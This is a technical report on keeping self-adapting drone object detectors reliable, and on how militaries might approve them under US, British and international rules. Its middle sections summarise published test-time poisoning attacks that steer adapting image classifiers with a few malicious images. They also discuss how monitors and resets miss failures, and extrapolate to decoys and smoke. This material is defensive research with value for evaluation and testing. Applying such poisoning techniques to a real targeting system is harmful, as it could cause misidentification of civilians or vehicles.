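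Freezing the teacher limits how much the student can learn. CoTTA averaged 52.8 per cent over the 20 repeats with its moving teacher and 35.4 per cent with a frozen one. But the moving teacher's lead may not last. In a test with 100 repeats, CoTTA with a teacher that updated even more slowly was ahead of the frozen-teacher version after 20 repeats but later fell well below it.

Sójka and colleagues also measured negative flips, which are images that the original model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. CoTTA was the most accurate method in that test, yet its negative flips increased steadily over the 20 repeats. Such an increase could serve as an early warning, but counting negative flips requires true labels.

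### Better in one kind of weather, worse in another

Adaptation can also erase what a model learned in its original training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *AcTTA* (2026) argues that every practical test of adaptation should measure it. A method can pass a forgetting test on one stream of images and fail it on another. DUA did badly in clear weather on SHIFT, but in the tests by Li, Wu and colleagues it lost almost nothing on undamaged images after adapting to 15 kinds of damage, scoring 44.1 against 44.2 for the unadapted detector.

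A check before and after a mission can also miss a temporary failure. With a transformer backbone, ActMAD scored 28.2 on images with altered brightness, then 1.1 on low-contrast images, where the unadapted detector scored 12.9. It scored 16.7 on the next kind of damage and by the end was back at 36.3 on undamaged images, seven points below the unadapted detector. Someone who saw only that final score could not tell that ActMAD had been almost useless for part of the run.

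Sometimes accuracy rises in one condition and falls in another. In the repeated fog test by Song and colleagues, WHW's late decline occurred only in light fog. Over the same rounds, its score rose from 42.4 to 43.7 in the thickest fog and from 52.2 to 52.7 in medium fog. ActMAD ended the test behind the unadapted detector in light fog but 13 points ahead of it in the thickest fog. Anyone who checked only thick fog would have concluded that both methods were still helping.

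### Adapting to a convoy or an empty field

Suppose a drone follows a convoy of trucks for ten minutes and updates its detector ten times a second. At FogTTA's rate, the original weights then make up only 0.25 per cent of the teacher's average. If the student has learned that large dark shapes are nearly always trucks, so has the teacher. When the convoy leaves, the detector may label a bus or a barn as a truck. Filming an empty field could instead train the detector to classify everything as background.

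Sójka and colleagues imitated such scenes by sorting test images by class, so that similar objects arrived together. This lowered accuracy even with frozen teachers, though frozen teachers still did better than moving ones. The number of classes may also matter. In Lim and colleagues' tests, over 20 visits to the same conditions, ETA's accuracy rose from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent on a dataset with 1,000 classes but fell from 41.2 to 34.2 per cent on one with 109. Lim and colleagues suggest that predictions become skewed more easily when there are fewer classes. A military detector with ten classes might be even more vulnerable.

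### Restoring the original weights

Resets remove accumulated errors even if nobody has noticed them. RDumb resets after every 1,000 updates of 64 images each, or about every 107 minutes at ten frames a second. In a tuning test, resetting eight times as often lowered accuracy from 46.7 to 42.1 per cent, while resetting half as often lowered it only to 46.4. ETA needed about 12,500 images to reach its best accuracy on a new kind of image damage, so frequent resets leave it little time to benefit.

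More elaborate methods have struggled to beat periodic resets. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, designed PeTTA to detect when a model is drifting towards collapse and adjust its updates. On the medium version of CCC, Lim and colleagues measured 22.6 per cent for PeTTA, 16.9 for the frozen model and 39.4 for periodic resets. Sójka and colleagues, apparently using the same difficulty of CCC, measured 13.4 for PeTTA, 16.8 for the frozen model and 37.0 for periodic resets.

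A reset cannot correct a failure that begins and ends between resets. On a 110-minute flight, the first reset would come just before landing. Resetting also discards useful adaptation, so a drone still in fog would go back to using a detector that handles fog badly.

Lim and colleagues therefore reset only when predictions become unusually concentrated, and they start with the layers nearest the output, where they expect the damage to begin. Their measure is

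$$C = \sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where p_c is the probability of class c in the average prediction for a batch. With four equally likely classes, C is −1.39. If one class has 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, C is −0.17. A reset follows when C rises above its own moving average. With ROID, an adaptation method that already mixes some of the original weights back in, these selective resets reached 22.2 per cent on the hard version of CCC, compared with 15.4 for periodic ones.

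A convoy can produce the same value as a collapse, −0.17. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that skewed predictions may reflect skewed data, but argue that a false alarm does little harm. In their test, lowering the threshold raised accuracy even though it caused more unnecessary resets. A false alarm may do more harm if the reset removes part of a drone's fog adaptation while it is watching a convoy. A very slow collapse could also go undetected, because the moving average would rise along with C.

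### Staying close to the approved weights

Another safeguard limits how far the weights can move from their original values. EATA does this with a penalty, which helped a ResNet-50 but not every network. With a transformer, EATA scored 38.5 per cent on the medium version of CCC, compared with 42.0 per cent without adaptation. Press and colleagues found that a stronger penalty did not stabilise it. Results also vary between studies, as EATA scored 8.7 per cent on the hard version in Press and colleagues' test but only 0.8 per cent in Lim and colleagues', where the frozen model scored 1.3 per cent.

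The distance an update moves a detector's weights is a poor measure of harm because some weights affect the output far more than others. A limit on that distance can stop large drifts but not a small change to an important weight. For example, lowering a single weight, the constant added to the raw output for "truck", by 2 would cut a truck's score from 0.80 to 0.35 and remove it from the display. Changing each of YOLOX-S's 8.94 million weights by 0.001 would move the detector further, a total distance of about 3, but might barely affect its output.

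Monitoring the size of the weights may also give a warning too late. Press and colleagues found that entropy minimisation makes weights grow continually, but that the growth became explosive only after accuracy had collapsed.

### Replaying stored test images

The most direct way to check for forgetting is to run the updated detector on stored images with known labels. If it used to find 90 of 100 trucks and now finds 60, it has become worse at finding trucks in those images, whatever its confidence scores are. But clear-day images test only clear-day accuracy. A detector could pass that test while missing every truck in the fog around it, or fail because it has adapted well to the fog. The stored set therefore needs labelled images of each expected kind of weather, and enough examples of each rare class to reveal a partial loss of accuracy.

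Replay also takes computing time. The embedded board considered earlier would need about 23 seconds to process 500 stored images, at 45 milliseconds each. A drone could not do this after every update, but a ground robot could do it while parked.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate a detector's accuracy from its own boxes. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses the overlapping candidate boxes that most detectors produce before removing duplicates. Many confident candidates around a confident final box suggest a correct detection. If an uncertain final box closely matches the area its even less certain candidates cover, the detector has probably repeated the same mistake. A linear formula, fitted on labelled images with artificial damage, converts these two signs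 into an estimate of mAP.

Other methods test whether boxes stay in place. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) removes some of the detector's features at random and measures how far the boxes move. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares boxes across altered copies of the same image. On two datasets, its score agreed in over 90 per cent of comparisons with measures that use true labels.

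All three methods depend on the boxes that the detector draws, so they can't account for a truck it fails to box. In Yoo and colleagues' formula, the reliability score is zero when no final box passes the confidence threshold, whether because the field is empty or because fog has lowered the detector's confidence in every truck to 0.1. The stability score can also be high for a false detection, such as a rock that looks like a truck in every altered copy of the image.

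Accuracy estimates based on a detector's confidence tend to be too high when conditions change, as *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found. It also found that the error is closely related to how far the predicted mix of classes departs from the true one. Its remedy compares the predictions with the class mix in the training labels, but a real convoy would also depart from that mix. *AETTA* (2024) estimates the accuracy of adapting classifiers by switching off random parts of the network and counting how often the answer changes. It has a similar difficulty because it lowers its estimate when predictions concentrate on a few classes, as they might for a real convoy.

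Comparing the model with a second network could help. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose network and measures how closely the model's own predictions match the combined ones. This should expose errors that the two networks don't share, but running the larger one on board may be impractical.

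Schirmer and colleagues' monitor for classifiers has a statistical guarantee. After each update, it replays labelled source images to find the uncertainty level that best separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose 35 per cent of new images exceed that level, and 8 per cent of source images exceeded it at the start even though the model classified them correctly. The monitor subtracts the second figure from the first and estimates that at least 27 per cent of the new answers are wrong. It raises an alarm when this minimum, after allowing for chance, exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance.

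The guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit missed failures. If the model becomes confident in its mistakes and only 10 per cent of images exceed the level, the estimated minimum falls to 2 per cent and the monitor raises no alarm. The monitor also averages over the whole period of use, which delays detection. Suppose the error rate is 15 per cent for 100,000 frames and then jumps to 60 per cent. Even with true labels, the average would take another 12,500 frames to pass 20 per cent, or about 21 minutes at ten frames a second. The guarantee also assumes that images are independent, but successive video frames are not.

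### When a frozen copy disagrees

A frozen copy of the approved detector can run alongside the adapted one and show where their detections differ. Suppose both process images of the same foggy valley on two mornings. On the first morning, adaptation has helped the detector find trucks in fog. On the second, the drone has just followed a convoy, and the adapted detector has learned to mistake dark rocks for trucks.

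| Which detector reports a truck | Reports each morning | Real trucks, first morning | Real trucks, second morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Only the adapted detector | 40 | 34 | 4 |
| Only the frozen detector | 5 | 2 | 4 |

On the first morning, the adapted detector finds 72 trucks and the frozen detector finds 40. On the second, each finds 42, but the adapted detector gives 36 false alarms and the frozen detector gives 1. The operator sees only the first column of numbers, which is the same both times. Trusting the more confident detector would not help, because adaptation may have raised confidence on both mornings.

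The disagreements do limit how much harm adaptation can have done. It can have made the detector miss at most the five trucks that only the frozen detector reported, and added at most 40 false alarms. If the two detectors hardly ever disagreed, adaptation could have done little damage, although both could still be missing the same trucks. Lim and colleagues use the rate of disagreement as a sign of how far conditions have moved from those in training, not as a count of errors.

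Telling the two mornings apart requires evidence from outside both detectors. If a person checked ten of the boxes that only the adapted detector drew, they would probably find eight or nine real trucks on the first morning and one on the second. In thick fog, they might need a thermal image or a closer pass to tell.

The frozen copy also uses computing time that adaptation needs. In the earlier estimate for YOLOX-S, the board had about 550 milliseconds left in each second after detection. Running the frozen copy on all ten frames would take 450 milliseconds, leaving too little time for a single 180-millisecond update. Running it on one frame a second would take only 45 milliseconds but could miss a disagreement that lasts only a few frames.

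## Can an adversary steer a detector that learns from what it sees?

Researchers have steered image classifiers that adapt during use, in one case with only ten altered images. A search found no published test of such an attack on an adapting detector, although one may exist. The attacks described below changed pixels digitally, which a battlefield opponent normally can't do. Smoke, decoys and lamps might still disrupt a detector that learns quickly, but that is an inference from tests on classifiers.

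### How one bad image can spoil later ones

A deceptive image can fool a frozen detector, but it doesn't change the weights the detector uses on later images. A detector that adapts may also learn from the deceptive image. Its weights or normalisation statistics change, and it may then make mistakes on images that nobody has tampered with. Researchers call this test-time poisoning. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defence that developers can wrap around existing adaptation methods.

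Poisoning of training data is an older danger, and testers have time to check for it before the detector is used, but not when a detector updates in flight. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of military object detectors, notes that thorough testing would reveal a poisoned detector that failed on an entire class.

Detectors can also fail in ways that tests on classifiers cannot measure. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes detectors that report "ghost" objects or miss real ones after training on poisoned data.

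### What the attacker knows and controls

The strongest attacker knows the model's weights after every update. A weaker attacker has only the original model, perhaps from a captured drone, or knows only the adaptation method and has similar training images. The risk also depends on whether the attacker sees the model's outputs and what share of the images they supply.

An attacker has a more direct route when malicious images share a batch with honest ones. Suppose a method computes its normalisation statistics from 200 images, 40 of them malicious. Those 40 change how the network rescales the other 160 before any weight has changed. If the method keeps nothing between batches, the effect ends with that batch. To harm later batches, the attacker has to alter the stored statistics or the weights. The Distribution Invading Attack of 2023 placed its malicious images in the same batches as honest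 ones, and *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reports that a small fraction was enough to take over the predictions.

The last assumption is that the attacker can set every pixel, as someone who uploads images to an online service can. An opponent facing a drone can change only the scene in front of the camera. Distance, viewing angle and sensor noise then affect how those changes appear in the image that reaches the detector.

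### Ten images against a fast learner

Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, attacked the adaptation methods DUA, Tent, RPL (a relative of Tent) and TTT, which updates a classifier's feature layers by training it to recognise rotated images. Their attacker knew the method and had similar training data, but did not know the model's design or weights or see its outputs. The images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

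Ten poisoned images cut the accuracy of a classifier using DUA from 76.2 to 41.8 per cent on undamaged photographs. The paper's introduction attributes this result to TTT, but its detailed results show that it is for DUA. DUA is vulnerable because its first updates are large. With the paper's settings, the first ten images supply more than half of the stored means and variances. The attacker did not need to tailor the images to a particular model.

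TTT's accuracy on blurred images fell from about 62 per cent to 31 per cent after 50 poisoned images. Tent and RPL lost accuracy more slowly. After 40 batches of 200 poisoned images, Tent lost 12.5 points in artificial fog and RPL lost 7.7. When only about a fifth of Tent's input was poisoned, it lost 4.9 points.

The damage faded once the model received unpoisoned images again. On blurred images, DUA scored 66.2 per cent after 500 poisoned images followed by 500 unpoisoned ones, but 44.4 per cent when the unpoisoned ones came first. The unadapted model scored 58.1 per cent. By that stage each new image counts for about half a per cent of DUA's statistics, so the latest 500 make up over 90 per cent of them and largely determine the result. Cong and colleagues accept that the attacked models recover, but argue that a temporary drop in performance could cause an accident.

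### Weaker assumptions and a better attack

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier tests exaggerated the danger. In Cong and colleagues' tests, the attacker could poison a model before it had adapted to any benign images, and the Distribution Invading Attack required access to the current weights and to other users' images. Su and colleagues' attacker has the original model and sees outputs only for its own images, which arrive between batches of benign ones.

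Under these limits, the earlier attacks had little effect. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificially damaged images, the strongest raised the average error of seven adaptation methods from 18.3 to 21.7 per cent. Su and colleagues then designed two attacks that raised the average error to about 36 per cent.

The table shows the percentage of unpoisoned images that each model got wrong. The "worst attack" columns give the highest error in the study's main comparison of attacks, which spread the poisoned batches evenly through the stream.

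| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.8 | 43.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Tent | 19.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 45.2 | – | – |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 59.9 |

Under attack, Tent and EATA did worse than the frozen model on CIFAR-10-C, but every method tested on ImageNet-C still beat it. Adaptation can therefore remain worthwhile when the original model performs very poorly. In milder conditions there is less to gain, so the same attack could more easily make adaptation harmful. Resistance to poisoning is weak evidence of long-term stability. The attack barely affected CoTTA, yet CoTTA fell far below the frozen model in Press and colleagues' long test, which had no attacker.

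Even this attacker is powerful, since it supplies half of all the images and may change each pixel by up to 30 per cent of the full brightness range. It also benefits from access to the model's answers. When Su and colleagues prepared the images using only the original model, EATA's error reached at most 23.8 per cent instead of 45.2, but Tent's still reached 63.0.

### Replacing the mean with the median

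Batch normalisation usually subtracts the mean of a channel's values, and a single extreme value can move the mean by any amount. If nine values are 1 and one is 51, the mean is 6, but the median, or middle value, is still 1. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) therefore subtract the median in *MedBN*, and prove that if an attacker controls fewer than half of the values, the median stays within the range of the others.

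MedBN protects the centre of the values but not their spread. With η for the median, it computes the spread ρ from

$$\rho^2 = \text{mean}\,(x-\eta)^2$$

In the example, this gives a spread of 15.8, compared with 15 for ordinary batch normalisation. If the edge of a truck gives a response of 3, ordinary normalisation turns it into (3 − 6)/15 = −0.2, which many networks then set to zero. MedBN turns it into (3 − 1)/15.8 = 0.13, so the edge remains but is faint. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave a strong defence but lowered accuracy substantially.

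MedBN was tested against an attacker who knew the weights, the defence, and every image and label in the batch. Each batch of 200 images included 40 malicious ones on CIFAR-10-C and 20 on ImageNet-C. The table compares the mean with the median for a method that only recomputes normalisation statistics. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | CIFAR-10-C, mean | CIFAR-10-C, median | ImageNet-C, mean | ImageNet-C, median |
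|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen image received the attacker's class | 83.9 | 19.2 | 97.8 | 0.4 |
| Error on honest images during a general attack | 31.0 | 22.3 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| Error without an attack | 14.9 | 15.2 | 66.6 | 69.6 |

On ImageNet-C, the median removed nearly all of the damage but lowered accuracy by about three points when there was no attack. A user who rarely faces attackers might not want to accept that loss.

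MedBN's protection weakens well before the attacker controls half the batch. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack success rate rose from 7 to 38 per cent as the malicious share grew from 5 to 40 per cent. If 40 per cent of the values are malicious and extremely high, the median is still an honest value, but it is higher than about five in six honest values.

MedBN also doesn't stop a model from learning the wrong thing from malicious images. When Tent was used with MedBN, the error on benign images was 20.3 per cent if the attacker poisoned a single batch and 25.8 per cent if every batch contained malicious images. Without MedBN, the figures were 28.1 and 35.7 per cent. Many transformer detectors don't use batch normalisation, so they have nothing for MedBN to replace.

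The test closest to detection was on segmentation. Park and colleagues took a network trained on Cityscapes, ran it on computer-generated street scenes, and put one malicious image in each batch of three. The attacker changed the class assigned to a chosen pixel in 69 per cent of attempts with ordinary normalisation and in none with MedBN.

### When the attacker adjusts to the defence

Park and colleagues also tested an attack that kept the median of the malicious values close to that of the benign ones. It was weaker, succeeding in only 7 per cent of attempts against Tent with MedBN. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) report a later attack that succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts against MedBN, even though they had prepared their images using a model with ordinary batch normalisation.

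Their attacker wants the classifier to misidentify objects that carry a chosen mark and classify everything else normally. Without MedBN, the attack succeeded in 79 to 96 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10-C and 88 to 97 per cent on ImageNet-C, depending on the adaptation method and the mark. The mix of predicted classes hardly changed, so a monitor that checks for concentrated predictions, such as Lim and colleagues' reset rule, would probably miss the attack. However, the attacker's images must be in the same batch as the marked objects, which is a demanding condition.

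Some adaptation methods skip images that leave the model uncertain, but this only partly protects against malicious images. Nguyen and Nguyen's malicious images made the classifier more certain than benign ones did. In Park and colleagues' test of two such filters, malicious images made up 20 per cent of a batch before filtering and at least 15 per cent afterwards.

Combining safeguards worked better. Su and colleagues added three, one after another, to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives the error on benign images under their two attacks, one that makes the model uncertain and one that makes it confidently wrong.

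| Safeguards | Attack that causes uncertainty | Attack that causes confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| Skipping uncertain images | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| Also requiring altered copies of an image to agree | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| Also averaging the weights over time | 19.8 | 20.2 |

With all three, the error was close to the 19.7 per cent that Tent reached without an attack. But the attackers had not designed their images to defeat this combination, and attacks adapted to a defence can succeed more often. In Nguyen and Nguyen's tests, CoTTA, which averages its weights, cut the attack's success rate to about 13 per cent, but a simple adjustment to the images raised it back to 41 per cent.

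Cong and colleagues tried defences that alter the incoming images, including compression, random resizing and fewer brightness levels. None of these stopped the attack on TTT. Training the classifier on examples of the attack did stop it, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images and made each round of training about 13 times as long.

### From altered pixels to smoke and decoys

Several steps separate these results from a battlefield, and most of them are untested.

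| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Malicious images make an adapting classifier fail on honest ones | Measured, with digital changes |
| The same happens to an adapting detector | No published test found; the small segmentation test comes closest |
| Smoke, lamps or decoys work in place of altered pixels | Untested in these studies |
| The effect survives changes in distance and viewpoint | Untested in these studies |
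| An opponent can fill enough of the view for long enough | Rough estimates only |
| The damage lasts after the drone has moved on | Measured for classifiers, which recovered after enough honest images |

The assumption that an attacker knows the original model is plausible, because an opponent may obtain it from a captured drone. Seeing the model's outputs is much harder, although a strike on a decoy would reveal one of them.

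Precise control of the detector seems the least likely to carry over to the field. An opponent could paint a mark on a vehicle, but Nguyen and Nguyen's attack also requires finely tuned changes to other images in the batch, of at most 6 per cent of the brightness range. The opponent would have to reproduce those changes with paint or lamps, without knowing the camera's distance or angle, and despite sensor noise.

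An adversary needs much less for crude disruption. Cong and colleagues disrupted DUA with images that were not tailored to any model, and Sójka and colleagues lowered the accuracy of adapting classifiers just by showing them similar objects together. An opponent might achieve something similar by controlling what a drone sees for several minutes, but this is also an extrapolation, since neither study used a real camera or a detector.

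How much of the view an opponent must change depends on the update rule. If the detector updates its normalisation statistics, the opponent usually has to change a large area. For a drone looking straight down from 100 metres, a decoy the size of a car covers about 0.1 per cent of the frame, so even 20 decoys would barely change the average brightness. Smoke can cover most of the frame, and the detector would then adjust to it as it would to fog. MedBN would not prevent this, because the median shifts once more than half of the values change. MedBN might help more against a few very bright lamps at night, which cover little area but could shift the mean a lot.

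In self-training, an adversary's influence depends instead on the number of objects the detector labels. The European military test frames described earlier contain about three objects each, so adding three convincing decoys would make half the objects in such a frame fake. If the detector labels the decoys as tanks, it trains on those errors. A frozen detector would also mislabel them, but the mistake would not affect its later detections. Fixed limits on how many labels one place can contribute might reduce this risk, but the detector would also learn less from a real convoy.

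Slow updates give an opponent less influence in a short time. At FogTTA's rate, ten bad frames would move the teacher's weights only about 1 per cent of the way towards those of its recent students, while a minute of bad frames at ten updates a second would move them 45 per cent of the way. A drone that passes over a decoy site is therefore much less exposed than one that circles above it. However, the teacher would recover just as slowly after the bad frames stopped.

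Switching between stored detectors limits the harm further, because the weights don't change in flight. Smoke might cause the system to choose its fog detector at the wrong moment, but the system could switch back as soon as the view clears.

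## How could armed forces approve a model whose weights change after fielding?

A test result is evidence about one version of a detector, with the weights it had during the test. Armed forces can approve that version, and they can approve a later one if it passes the same test before anyone uses it. They cannot test each version of a detector that updates itself several times a second, so they would have to approve the updating procedure and its limits. Published US rules call for new tests after a change but set out no way to approve a weapon that learns during a mission. The Pentagon was due to update its main directive on autonomous weapons by early September 2026, but a search of news up to 2 December found no new text.

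### What a test on 59 trucks can show

Suppose an army wants to be 95 per cent confident that a detector misses fewer than 5 per cent of trucks in fog. If the true miss rate were 5 per cent, the chance of finding every one of n trucks would be 0.95ⁿ. That chance drops below 5 per cent when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

so the detector has to find 59 trucks out of 59. The same applies to each class in each condition. Ten classes in clear weather, rain, fog, snow and darkness would take 2,950 objects, and they have to be largely independent. Fifty-nine successive frames of one parked truck are close to a single observation.

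A detector that misses only 1 per cent of trucks would still fail this test almost half the time. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer but requires more trucks.

| Misses allowed | Trucks needed | Chance that a detector with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

No detector in the tests described earlier comes near a 5 per cent miss rate in real darkness. The three YOLO models that Mahin and colleagues ran at night each found 5 of 22 trucks. A realistic requirement would be looser, and a test can show a miss rate below 30 per cent with only nine trucks if the detector finds them all. False alarms need a separate test on scenes without trucks.

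### Why an update weakens the evidence

An update can correct some errors and introduce others. If h is the share of trucks that only the old version finds, and g the share that only the new version finds, the miss rate m becomes

$$m_{new} = m_{old} + h - g$$

The old test result is still useful if h, the share of trucks that the old version detected but the new one misses, is small. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that h is below 1 per cent requires testing 299 trucks and finding none newly missed. Ignoring the old result and testing the new version afresh requires only 59 trucks.

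Repeating a test on stored, labelled images is called regression testing. Like the replay checks described earlier, it covers only the conditions in those images. It also becomes less reliable as developers reuse the images. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 5 per cent, on the same 59 trucks. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one version finds every truck. Real versions share many errors, so the chance would be lower, but still above the 5 per cent chance that the test was designed to allow.

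Onboard learning produces far more versions than anyone can test. At three updates a second, a 110-minute flight produces 19,800.

Some forms of adaptation avoid this problem. A method that corrects the statistics of each image and then discards them always gives the same output for the same image. The network and the correction together form one fixed function, so tests of that function remain valid. Those tests are weaker evidence if the detector retains information from earlier images, because its output then also depends on which images it has processed. A rule about learning in use would do better to restrict what the detector retains between images than to restrict every change inside the network.

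### What US rules require after a change

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's January 2023 rewrite added a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process. Under the 2023 text, a weapon whose operating state changes must be tested and evaluated again to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs US lawmakers, gives machine learning as an example of what might cause such a change.

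The phrase "operating state" is easier to apply to a new software release than to a stream of small updates. If every update counts as a change in operating state, a detector that learns in flight would need thousands of new tests per mission, which would effectively ban such learning. Exempting small updates could let the detector move far from the tested version without triggering a test. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

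More detail comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire tests of systems that use AI. Several of its requirements bear directly on changing weights:

- Test plans must state when, how and how often a model trains, including during the tests themselves, and identify the regression tests that this makes necessary.
- The program manager must set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding.
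- Testers must keep one set of test images away from the developers, which limits the problem of repeated attempts.
- Testers must support monitoring in the field, including the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.
- Live-fire tests must include data poisoning.

The manual is ambiguous about learning during use. It defines the ordinary test set as a check on the model "when intended learning is complete", which suits a detector whose weights stay fixed. Elsewhere it tells testers to examine unexpected behaviour as a system learns from operational data. It focuses on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types until test procedures mature. Self-training uses the same kind of loss as supervised learning, but the model generates its own labels, so a program manager could argue that the manual does or does not cover it. The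 manual also sets no minimum number of test objects.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid changes in a system's configuration undermine attempts to generalise from particular tests. It recommends testing throughout a system's life and lists fielded learning systems among those that need continuous validation. The guidebook offers advice to test teams but does not specify how much evidence each new version needs.

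Practice may also fall short of the written rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor. On three of the projects, officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so this may be settled later, but a system that changes in the field needs such monitoring more than most.

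### The overdue rewrite of Directive 3000.09

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. No new text has come to light, so the 2023 version is the latest available for judging what the Pentagon requires. The memorandum also ordered standard test methods for AI in national security within 120 days, but allows officials to keep them from the public.

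NSPM-11 has no specific provision for systems that learn in use, and its general requirements give reasons both for and against allowing them. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, which is a reason to adapt. But it also requires that no company or adversary be able to materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause mentions contracts as one way to ensure this, so it was probably written with suppliers in mind, but an opponent who used decoys to steer a learning detector would arguably be making such a modification too.

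Members of Congress disagree about how fast the Pentagon should revise its autonomous weapons directive. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon about the risks of a "compressed" rewrite, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on AI might be outdated within six months. The Senate's June version of the annual defence bill would have written some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and required the Pentagon to share details of its safety tests with Congress.

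### British policy and weapons reviews

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 (version 1.1, November 2024) sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to a summary by The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. Such standards assign responsibility to people but don't specify which tests to repeat after a weight change. The British policy behind the publication, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), comes closer by calling for regular review and testing of a system's performance limits, particularly as the system learns and evolves or enters a new setting. Britain therefore allows for learning systems in principle and makes approval a continuing task.

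Under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states must also determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own rules require legal reviews of weapons. In its 2006 guide for reviewers, the International Committee of the Red Cross also calls for a new review when a weapon that has already passed one is modified.

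How much a detector must change before this applies is a matter of judgement. A reviewer has to know how well the weapon can tell military objects from civilian ones. If the detector labelled 1 per cent of civilian buses as military trucks in tests, but 8 per cent after a month of learning, the facts behind the legal opinion would no longer be true, even though nobody had redesigned the weapon. In 2021, the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that selects its own targets could easily fit that description if its detector learns without limits, but might not if the detector stays within tested limits and resets regularly.

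### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Medical regulators face a similar problem with software that improves after its release. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan generally require one. A plan can also cover updates that the software makes automatically.

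A similar military plan might let a forward base retrain a truck detector on fog images from its own drones, keeping the same classes and network design. The base could release the new version only if it missed at most 2 of 124 trucks in fog, passed the original tests in clear weather, and did no worse than the old version on civilian buses. Any other change, such as a new class or a different camera, would go back to a central authority. Testers would agree on these conditions before anyone knew how well the update worked, so nobody could loosen them after a disappointing result.

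Other parts of the medical approval process transfer poorly to military use. A hospital can often check a diagnosis later against a biopsy or a specialist's opinion, but after a strike, nobody may be able to establish what the target was. Opponents will also change camouflage and build decoys to deceive a detector, a problem that medical scanners seldom face. An independent agency approves medical devices, while a defence ministry mostly approves its own weapons and may keep failures secret. A military plan would therefore need stricter limits and tests against deliberate deception, probably run by testers who do not report to the program they are judging.

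### Four ways to field a detector

The table compares four arrangements. The times are rough estimates that assume the necessary images and staff are available.

| Arrangement | Evidence needed | Time to respond to new conditions | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | One full test | Weeks or months, until the next release | It meets conditions that the test left out |
| Bank of approved models for different weather | A full test of each model, and of the system that chooses between them | The next frame, if someone foresaw the weather | The system chooses the wrong model |
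| Offline adaptation, regression tests and signed release | A full regression test of each release, with new images of the target conditions | One night to several days | The test images are too few or too familiar |
| Bounded onboard adaptation with reset | Many complete missions in each condition | Minutes | An untested version makes an error in flight |

A frozen model, whose weights stay fixed after fielding, is the easiest to approve, but its test results become less reliable over time. If an opponent repaints vehicles or covers them with netting, the miss rate changes even though the weights stay the same. Every copy makes the same errors, so a disguise that fools one drone will fool every drone running the model. Testers have to examine the exact version that will run on the drone, because converting the weights to 8-bit numbers also changes them. The Department of Defense's manual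 requires testers to consider the effects of such conversions.

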